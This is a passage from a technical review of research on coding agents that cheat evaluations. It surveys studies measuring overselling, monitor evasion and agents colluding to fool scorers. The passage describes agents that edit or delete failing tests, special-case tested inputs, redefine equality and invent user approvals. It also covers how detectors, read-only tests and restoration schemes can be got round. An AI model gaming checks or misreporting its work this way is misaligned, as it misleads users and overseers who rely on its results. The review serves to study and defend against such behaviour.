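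Some of Fable's cheating was easy to miss. peralice first took the flagged runs for mistakes by the grader, because Fable's reports seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the reports differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solution did. A grader that relied on those reports would have accepted false evidence.

Cheating can also ruin a test as a measure of ability. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in mid-2026 and, as Forkast reported, detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated before. METR then declined to endorse the model's scores on long tasks, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL* (2026). There is no good way to score such runs. If an agent passes by exploiting a bug in the evaluation, counting the run as a success credits the agent with a task it didn't do. Counting the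 run as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly. Dropping the run biases the sample toward tasks on which the agent had less reason to cheat.

Cheating can greatly inflate scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high.

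Those two averages also allow a rough estimate of something like *t*. Cheated passes made up 15.4% of runs and failures 58.5%. If the cheated runs would otherwise have failed, the agents turned about 21% of would-be failures into passes, though largely by finding the answers rather than falsifying anything.

### Rates in real use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions instead of designed tests. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from the internal work of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. Zhang looked for "overselling", where the agent makes its work seem more complete or better verified than the transcript supports, and "monitor evasion", where the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission.

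Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric. A case counted as severe if the behavior was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences. While developing the rubrics, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe rating. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%, roughly 90 sessions each. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%.

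These figures don't explain the gap between the two collections, which had different users and probably different kinds of work. Zhang also warns against comparing models within the data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

One agent had to convert a project's integration tests to a new format. It couldn't convert one of them, deleted it, and reported that the tests were converted. In another session, which Transluce uses as a worked example in its rubric, the agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The interview tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. After each one, the agent wrote down a specific choice the user had supposedly made, and it saved the list as a record of decisions. The user found out only because the list puzzled them.

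At a rate of 1.8% per session, the chance of at least one severe case of overselling in 50 independent sessions is 60%. The published rates leave out milder cases, such as an agent that lists a web page as verified when it could not open the page.

Sessions are not always independent either, so a per-run rate is a poor guide to the behaviour of a group of agents that can pool their discoveries. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another shared a message board, where they organised joint projects to fool or tamper with a benchmark's automated scorer.

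In other records of developers' sessions, misbehavior became less common overall, but agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of what remained.

### Tampering and other cheating

None of these headline rates measures evidence tampering alone. The definitions overlap, but each also includes conduct that leaves the evidence accurate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools, uses a similarly broad definition.

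| Source | Tampering that it counts | Other conduct that it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer | Crossing a boundary; reaching a goal in a way that undermines it |
| Thaman | Tampering with functions that affect the evaluation | Skipping verification steps; inferring answers from nearby metadata |
| Kouremetis | None among the main methods described | Looking up published solutions; reading answers from the evaluation's own systems |
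| Transluce | Editing or deleting failing tests; inventing results or approvals | Skipping reviews; bypassing checks; claiming certainty without having checked |

Copied and invented results need different defences. If an agent copies an answer from a published solution, a signed record will still show a true result, so the designers have to cut off access to the solution. If an agent invents the result, a record made outside its reach will show that the test never ran.

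Cheating can occur without any suspicious action. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 solutions from its results because Fable 5.2 had recalled the published fixes from its training. The agent hadn't edited a test or searched for an answer. Its code could well be correct, and the score was misleading only as a measure of whether the agent could work out the fixes itself.

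Editing a test isn't always tampering, because tests can have bugs. A count of edited test files would therefore include repairs as well as tampering. The criterion in Transluce's rubric is whether the edited test can still tell good work from bad. Suppose the fifth test of the date function had expected 3 days by mistake. An agent that changed the 3 to the correct 2 would be repairing the test, because correct code would then pass. An agent that changed a correct 2 to the 1 that its own code returns would be tampering, because wrong code would then pass.

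Different detection methods can give different counts of reward hacking from the same runs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used three on the same programming tasks: unit tests hidden from the agent, language-model judges, and a check for edited test files. The file check can't detect special-casing, because special-casing doesn't change the test files. The hidden tests can catch it, but code with ordinary bugs fails them too. Other researchers avoid this ambiguity by writing tests that contradict the specification, so that any pass must involve cheating, but such tasks provide little evidence about how often an agent cheats when it could succeed honestly.

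The reported cheating rate also depends on the denominator. Kouremetis notes that earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from one cybersecurity benchmark and in 3.4% of successful transcripts. The comparable figure in the new study was 37.1% of passes, and those cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs.

### Difficulty and instructions

Agents cheat more when honest work is less likely to succeed, as comparing the effort of honest work and tampering would predict. Thaman varied difficulty partly by chaining tasks so that later steps depended on earlier ones, and exploit rates rose with the length of the chain. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that commercial models' training suppresses reward hacking only while the models can still feasibly solve the task honestly.

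Rogero's (2026) review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, similarly finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier paths are blocked. This may partly explain why benchmark results differ from everyday use, where much of a developer's work consists of small changes that the agent can make without difficulty. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes giving agents very difficult work that is hard to check and letting them run unattended for a long time, and expects this to make overselling both more common and more visible. A user with easier tasks could reasonably report that the same agent is honest.

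Instructions also change the rate, but not always in the intended direction. Kouremetis first told the models to solve the challenges legitimately and not to search for solutions. The strictest prompt also listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Kouremetis's measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% under the baseline prompt to 8.5% under the strictest one. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating.

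The prompts also led models to search the web less, so probing the evaluation's own systems made up a larger share of the remaining cheating. Probing is a greater risk to the evidence than web searching, because an agent that gets into those systems may be able to alter the evidence as well as read it.

### Agents that recognise a test

Fable 5.2's rate on the honeypots may be low because the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. If so, test results would understate how often it cheats elsewhere. peralice took one honeypot on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

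Fable 5.2 may behave better because it knows it is being tested, or because it infers from the sentence what the testers want. An agent that is unsure whether a shortcut is allowed could take the mention of "behaviour" as a sign that it isn't, and Kouremetis's explicit prohibitions lowered cheating by a similar proportion. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing the sentence with one that forbids the shortcut without mentioning a test. peralice chose this sentence because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, ran it on one environment, and calls the findings very tentative.

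peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The task was not built as a honeypot, but its grader happened to be weak, timing only part of the program. Fable moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed part and tuned the program to the evaluation's own data. Based on this result, peralice judges that Fable lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and is unusual only in how rarely it exploits honeypots.

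Anthropic's own tests also found more recognition of testing in Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses these results and points out that Anthropic's report gives little indication of whether the model's choices became better or worse as a result, or by how much.

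OpenAI has likewise concluded that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. But this awareness doesn't always help the agent. Forkast describes one assessment in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted. In about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about which behavior they were measuring.

Real sessions largely avoid this problem because the users aren't running a test. Transluce's low rates are therefore more reassuring than equally low rates from a honeypot, at least for the kinds of task in its data.

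### How training reinforces tampering

Training rewards a pass obtained by tampering as much as an honest one, so it reinforces both. Common training methods reinforce them more strongly on hard tasks.

One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

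*A* = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the behavior in an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. Suppose a model attempts the date function 16 times, failing honestly 15 times and passing once by editing the fifth test. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The tampered attempt gets an *A* of 3.87, while each honest failure gets −0.26.

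On an easy task where 15 of 16 attempts pass honestly, each pass gets an *A* of 0.26. The single tampered pass on the hard task therefore counts 15 times as much as an honest pass on the easy one. This weighting makes sense when rare successes are genuine, since they contain the most useful information about how to solve a difficult problem, but it reinforces a rare forgery just as strongly.

Tampering has to happen by chance before training can reinforce it. If the model tampers in one attempt in 1,000, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain any tampering. If it tampers in one attempt in 20, more than half of the groups do. The tampering rate can therefore stay near zero for much of a training run and then climb steeply. If the model tampers successfully in all 16 attempts, they all get the same reward and every advantage *A* is zero. From that point, training on the task does not push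 the model back toward honest work.

Comparisons between models fit this account. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9%, according to notes on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. DeepSeek built both on the same base model but trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. V3 also learned from curated examples of good answers, so some of the gap may come from R1-Zero's lack of that training. In other tests, reinforcement learning for reasoning also substantially raised the rate at which models exploit their instructions, while a larger budget for reasoning raised it only weakly.

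Researchers at Anthropic studied the process directly in 2025, using coding environments from the company's real model training. They gave a model knowledge of possible exploits, in one version through specially written documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those exploits worked, and it learned to use them. At about the point when it was hacking successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misalignment scores also began to rise on six broader tests unrelated to passing unit tests.

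The documents alone had not raised those scores, so the change came from the reinforcement learning. When the researchers penalised hacking in the same environments, the misalignment scores did not increase. The experiment shows what can follow once a model finds the exploits, but not how soon it would find them by itself, because the researchers had supplied that knowledge. According to Faisal, further work that Anthropic published in August 2026 reached a similar result, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

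### What lowers the rate

Closing the exploits has the strongest quantitative evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to harden the environment cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. Hardening also helps during training, because a failed exploit earns no reward and so is not reinforced.

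How well a penalty works depends heavily on the detector. If the developer sets the reward for a detected tampering attempt to 0 in the group of 16, all 16 rewards are equal, so training doesn't discourage the attempt. Tampering that the detector misses still gets an *A* of 3.87, so the model gradually learns the forms that go undetected.

If the developer instead gives a detected attempt a reward of −1, its *A* becomes −3.87. When the detector catches a share *q* of tampering, the average *A* for a tampered attempt is 3.87 × (1 − 2*q*), which is negative only if the detector catches more than half. A reward of −10 would give the same result, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. So on tasks that the model never solves honestly, improving the detector helps a lot under this method, but making the penalty harsher has no effect.

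Instructions have a weaker effect. Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it, both in Kouremetis's tests and during the training runs in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*.

Anthropic's researchers also tried the opposite instruction, telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the hacking mostly stopped spreading into wider misalignment, probably because the model no longer learned to associate its own behavior with breaking rules. This helps prevent other harms but doesn't make the evidence any more reliable.

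Developers have clearly made progress by some combination of these methods. Between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 14.1% to 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models all scored below 20%, compared with 62.8% for the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates alone don't show which change in training was responsible, or how much of the improvement would carry over to a task that the agent doesn't recognise as a test. Training against cheating in artificial environments could teach a model to avoid cheating or to recognise artificial environments, and only the first would make its test results more trustworthy when a customer relies on them.

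## Do agents edit the tests, and do read-only tests stop them?

The most direct way to turn a failing run into a pass is to edit the test. Agents do this, sometimes against explicit instructions. Making the tests read-only prevents such edits, but the agent can still read the tests and fit its code to them. Several recent models cheat almost entirely in that way.

### What an edit can change

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, says the things an agent may alter include expected outputs, assertions (the comparisons in a unit test), markers that skip a test, and stored test data.

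The fifth test of the date function, which spans a leap day, expects 2, but the faulty function returns 1. Besides changing the expected value to 1, the agent could weaken the assertion so that any positive whole number passes. The test would still run, but almost any code would satisfy it. The agent could also mark the test as skipped or delete it, and a grader that checks only for failures would find none. Or it could change the input to 27 February 2023 and 1 March 2023. These dates are 2 days apart, so the edited test is correct, but it no longer involves a leap year.

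A reviewer would probably find the changed dates hardest to spot, because every assertion in the edited test is correct. The function still gets leap years wrong after any of these edits.

### Tests that no correct solution can pass

When an agent passes the tests on an ordinary task, someone has to work out whether it wrote correct code or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by taking two existing benchmarks and altering their tests to contradict the specification, the written description of what the code should do. The benchmarks are LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench, in which the agent has to fix bugs reported in real open-source projects.

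Every task comes in two impossible versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value. For example, the fifth test of the date function might require 3 days instead of 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the original assertion and adds another with the same input but a different expected value. The date function would then have to return both 2 and 3 for the same two dates.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each test against the benchmark's official fix and against the unchanged code, and discarded it if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions. The final sets contained 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

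The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop if a test contradicted the specification. An agent can pass a task only by changing a test or writing code that violates the specification, so its pass rate is also its cheating rate, without anyone having to judge individual runs.

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models, all of them now old. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 did somewhat better on the conflicting version, where its pass rate fell to 54%.

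On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%, or three of 103. In that experiment the models had no tools and saw the tests only as text, so they couldn't have edited them. But the rates stayed low when the researchers supplied tools, at about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Sonnet 4, as Gabor and colleagues read them from the published chart. The lack of tools therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference. A large project may offer more ways to cheat and more plausible excuses for doing so.

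Within SWE-bench, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks, whereas *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that exploit rates rise with difficulty. Both results can hold because difficulty makes cheating more attractive by lowering the chance of honest success, and on an impossible task that chance is already zero. Difficulty then only makes cheating harder work. Zhong and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent may need longer to understand a difficult project even if it is only looking for a shortcut.

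### Four ways to pass an impossible test

Zhong and colleagues found transcripts in which agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested input, redefined what it means for two values to be equal, or kept a record of earlier calls so that the same input could produce different answers.

*ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which GPT-5 passed a contradictory test by redefining equality. The task came from Django, the website framework, and the altered test required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 first added the requested feature correctly, noticed the contradiction and submitted its work without touching the tests. That submission scored zero. After five failed attempts with correct code, it placed the error code inside an object that counts as equal to any string. Every test then passed, because the altered test used the agent's own code to decide whether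 two values matched.

In another Django task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 faced two identical calls with different expected results. It added a counter to the program so that the second call returned the second result. The test relied on the program always handling the same input in the same way.

The methods differed by model family. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where Claude Opus 4 classified the successful runs, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheating runs, while the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly special-cased, and the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder again mostly edited tests. Special-casing is a natural choice there because one exception in the code is enough to satisfy a single wrong test, but special-casing alone can't satisfy two assertions that require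 different answers for the same input.

These figures include every edited test as cheating, but many of the edits were repairs. In one run, Sonnet 3.7 fixed a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and then found that an altered test required two references to the same object to be different. It confirmed with a separate script that the test was wrong, reversed the assertion and reported the change. The edit disobeyed its instructions, but it was a repair by the criterion in Transluce's rubric, because the test could now distinguish good code from bad. Gabor and colleagues likewise say that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable.

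GPT-5's 76% is therefore a rate of rule-breaking and shouldn't be treated as a rate of evidence tampering. On a one-off task, an agent that corrects the test can deliver correct code, while an agent that obeys the ban on editing and special-cases the input delivers wrong code. The ban is still justified, because a grader given only five passes can't distinguish a repair from tampering, and an agent allowed to repair tests can also tamper with them.

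### Newer models mostly change their code

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, but also said that they would accept the task when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

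| Model | Attempts with cheating | Attempts in which the agent edited the test file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

Agents edited the test file in 27 of the 467 cheating attempts, or about 6%. In the other 94%, they changed their own code until it passed the wrong test, so making the test file read-only would not have stopped them. Even for Qwen3.7-Plus, preventing the edits would have lowered the cheating rate only from 69% to 54%, assuming none of the blocked agents special-cased the tests instead.

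The comparison with Zhong and colleagues' results suggests that agents have moved away from editing tests, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. Adding a special case is easy in a function of a few lines but can be awkward in a large project. The two Claude models' clean record also depends on the set-up. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible LiveCodeBench tasks by special-casing.

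### Access, instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also measured how changing the agents' working conditions affected results on the original, solvable tasks. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also lowered honest performance, because agents use the tests to find their own mistakes.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the tests | Fell to near zero | Agents solved fewer |
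| Making the tests read-only | Ended gains from test edits; other methods remained | Recovered the performance lost by hiding the tests |
| Using the strictest prompt instead of a looser one | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% | No significant change |
| Allowing several submissions instead of one | Average rose from 33% to 38% | Average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% |
| Letting the agent stop and flag the task | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Small loss |

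The few passes with hidden tests are exceptions to the rule that every pass involves cheating. Most of those agents seem to have written code general enough to pass the altered test without knowing what it required.

Read-only access to the tests helped most with models such as Opus 4.1 that mainly edited tests. It did not stop models from special-casing tests or redefining comparisons, which accounted for much of the OpenAI models' cheating.

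The prompt experiment used conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four prompts prohibited changes to the tests, and the loosest also told the model to pass all of them. The strictest told it to look for flawed tests, stop if it found one, and not adjust its code just to pass. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts, and o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest. Strict wording helped much less on SWE-bench, where a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

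Ozer and Nti obtained an even larger effect with newer models. They added an instruction to follow the specification over a contradictory test, leave that test failing, and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. In the matching attempts without the instruction, five of the models cheated, doing so 88% of the time. Much of the cheating on these small tasks therefore came from how the models resolved the conflict between following the specification and passing the tests. Designers can't rely on an instruction like this to settle conflicts they don't foresee.

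The option to stop probably worked for a related reason, which is that it let agents avoid repeated reports of failure. In the standard set-up, an agent that submitted correct code received a report of failed tests and another chance, up to ten times. GPT-5's Django run shows that an agent that starts by following the rules can stop following them under these conditions. With the new option, the agent could end its run immediately by submitting a set phrase that asked for human intervention. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1, for reasons that aren't clear from the experiment.

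A read-only test file makes it more important to give the agent an honest way to finish. If a test is wrong and the agent can't correct it, the agent can pass only by writing bad code.

### Three ways to detect cheating

Most real tasks are solvable, so passing the tests doesn't show whether an agent cheated. *EvilGenie*, by Gabor and colleagues, compares three ways to detect cheating on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent could read and change both the test cases and the program that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

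The study ran three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems whose tests matched the specification, Codex hard-coded answers (wrote the expected outputs into its program) 0.7% of the time, and Claude Code 2.1%. On the other nine problems, whose tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers, the three agents hard-coded answers between 22% and 44% of the time. Those rates are very rough because they come from only nine problems.

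A check for edited files across all 462 runs found one edited test program and a few deleted ones, all by Gemini. Gemini deleted the programs after the tests had passed, apparently to tidy up. Its edit removed a time limit, among other changes, but the code it submitted was correct and passed the original tests. The check worked as designed but found no case in which an edit hid wrong code.

**Hidden tests.** Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that worked for some inputs without solving the whole problem, and four were honest mistakes, such as code that was too slow. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, including the hidden ones, as did three hacks on the problems with faulty tests. In other runs, the agent hard-coded some answers and still failed the visible tests, so a researcher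 who examined only passing runs would have missed these attempts.

A model judge read the problem statement and the final code. GPT-5, as the judge, made one false accusation and missed no known hacks on the problems with sound tests. On the problems with faulty tests, it made two false accusations and missed two hacks. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge hadn't seen the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect case could look like an ordinary mistake.

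The judge was the best of the three, but the evidence for this is weak. The 308 submissions used to compare judges included only 12 confirmed positives. People reviewed mainly the runs that a detector had flagged, so they would probably not have counted a hack that all the detectors missed.

Judges also did worse on larger programs. Zhong and colleagues gave transcripts of known cheating to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Both models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50%, and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the task was to make Django use a new option name instead of an outdated one. Opus 4.1 did this correctly, failed the altered test, and then gave the outdated name priority. It described the change as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted this.

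### What read-only access secures

A read-only test file guarantees that the inputs, assertions and expected values are the ones the designers wrote. If the log is genuine, a record of five passes then refers to the right five tests, but a pass may still not mean what the designers intended.

The agent can still read the answers and special-case them. It can also return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects. A grader can prevent this second exploit by taking the output as a plain number and comparing it with the answer outside the program that runs the agent's code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* uses a stricter grader of this kind to audit the agents' results. Such a grader doesn't catch special-casing, because the output really is the expected number.

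Files other than the tests can matter as much as the tests, because some determine which tests run or how the results are reported. An agent can still edit those files if only the test files are read-only.

Thaman tested file protection by itself, giving agents read-only access to the files they needed and removing others that might reveal answers. This lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.1%, while the full set of hardening measures lowered it to 0.8%. Read-only access alone may have achieved less, since some of the drop may have come from removing files.

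*RewardHackingAgents* protected the scoring code instead. In about half of the runs, the agents changed the code that computed their score, but this never affected the result when the researchers scored with an untouched copy. The protection made typical runs 25% to 31% longer. It did not stop scripted attacks from training on the test data, which they could do in every run until the researchers separately blocked access to it. The experiment used small, weak models. Its runs were split equally between two agent designs, so one design may account for most of the tampering.

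### Locking the tests and restoring them

Designers can lock the tests while the agent works, or let the agent change them and restore the originals before scoring. Locking ensures that every run uses the original tests, including the runs whose results the agent cites, while restoring them ensures this only for the final scoring run.

Suppose the agent changes the fifth expected value to 1, runs the tests, gets five passes and changes the value back to 2. The log accurately records a real run, and the test file matches the original. A grader that accepts the cited log will miss the failure, which rerunning the tests would reveal. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 edited a test, ran it and undid the edit.

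| What the agent does | Tests locked during the work | Tests restored before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a test and leaves the edit in place | Prevented | The score is safe; the agent's own logs may mislead |
| Edits a test, runs it and undoes the edit | Prevented | The score is safe; the agent's own logs may mislead |
| Special-cases the tested inputs | Still works | Still works |
| Redefines comparison | Still works | Still works |
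| Adds a file that steers the test run | Still works if the agent can add files | Still works if the file survives |

This difference matters because an evidence requirement encourages the agent to cite its own test runs. Restoring the original tests is enough only if the grader ignores those logs and judges by a fresh run. In their read-only condition, Zhong and colleagues also reverted modified tests before scoring, so their results show that edits no longer earned a pass, but not whether the agents' own logs were reliable.

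Restoring the tests can also destroy evidence of tampering if the grader overwrites an edited test without first comparing it with the original. The scoring system in *RewardHackingAgents* avoids this by recording whether the agent altered the evaluation code, even though it computes the score elsewhere. Read-only tests can provide similar evidence if the system records failed attempts to edit them.

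Locking the tests can block legitimate work, because programmers often have good reasons to change them. For example, if a user asks an agent to make a function count both the first and last day, the old expected values become wrong, and the agent can't finish the job without editing the tests. A designer could let the agent propose new tests in a separate file and have a person approve them before they count as evidence.

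Restoration has to cover more than the obvious files. SWE-bench's grader resets the test files on its list but keeps other files the agent has added, and *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) shows that such a file can change the reported results. *BeyondSWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, is stricter. It transfers the agent's changes to a fresh container, a clean, isolated copy of the software environment, and restores all the test files before running them. This removes altered settings and leftover files from the agent's workspace. But the agent's code is transferred too, so if the agent has read the tests, a function that recognises the five pairs of dates will still pass.

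## What if the tests are intact and the code is fitted to them?

Special-casing can defeat an evidence requirement even when all the evidence is authentic. The log accurately records five passes on the designers' own tests, but the agent fitted the code to inputs it knew the tests would use. Read-only tests and signed logs don't help, because the passes are genuine and the problem is that the tests don't cover other inputs.

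### From a single branch to a bent rule

The date function fails its fifth test because it ignores the leap day between 28 February and 1 March 2024. Each change in this table would make that test pass. The columns show what the function would then return for the same two dates in four different years.

| Change to the function | 2024 (tested) | 2028 | 2023 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: the correct answers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
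| Return 2 for the tested pair of dates | 2 | 1 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| Treat 2024 as the only leap year | 2 | 1 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| Add a day to any span from February to March | 2 | 2 | 2 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) |
| Treat every fourth year as a leap year | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 (wrong) |

A branch for the tested pair is easy to spot because it contains the test's dates. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, recommends changing a suspicious input slightly and running the code again. Moving the second date to 2 March 2024 would expose this branch. The February-to-March rule is harder to find because it contains no date from the tests and looks like a general rule. It passes all five tests unless another one covers the end of February in a non-leap year. An honest programmer could easily write the every-fourth-year rule, so the code alone may not show whether its author was cheating or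 mistaken.

Agents produce this whole range without anyone telling them to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models speed up programs for graphics chips. In each round a model proposed a new version, and the harness kept it if it gave correct results and ran faster on a few measured configurations. Gallego then ran the final version once on a configuration not used in the search. Of the 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster, 16 did not show the gain on the new configuration. Two of those had no room to improve because the hardware was already at its limit, which leaves 14, or 26% of the 53.

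One of them had a fast branch for what the model called "the benchmark case". It ran eight times faster than the original there and 10% slower on the unseen configuration. Another, by Claude Opus 4.7, had no such branch, so a reviewer who searched the code for suspicious conditions would have found nothing. The model rewrote a shared routine in a way that doubled the speed in the measured mode and made the program about three times slower in the unmeasured one, which the model never mentioned in its reasoning.

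### Visible features and hidden combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem on much larger programs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete system from a written specification. The systems range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The researchers then score the result again with held-out tests that combine the features.

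For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately. A held-out test does all of these in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as

Δ = pass rate on the visible tests − pass rate on the held-out tests

The experiments used Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode with models that are now old, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. A separate search program repeatedly prompted the agent for improvements and chose between versions by their visible score.

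Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size alone predicts the gap poorly (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000.

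The most extreme program came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up each input in the table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program discarded this compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

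Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. The researchers don't consider such failures deliberate, so "reward hacking gap" is a loose name for what they measured. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with a lack of skill, though the customer gets a faulty database whatever the cause.

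Better visible tests didn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, the C compiler's rose by 25 points, and several others barely moved. More searching didn't reliably help either. In an earlier study that they include as an appendix, the share of graphics-chip optimisations that raised the visible score without helping real workloads went from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100.

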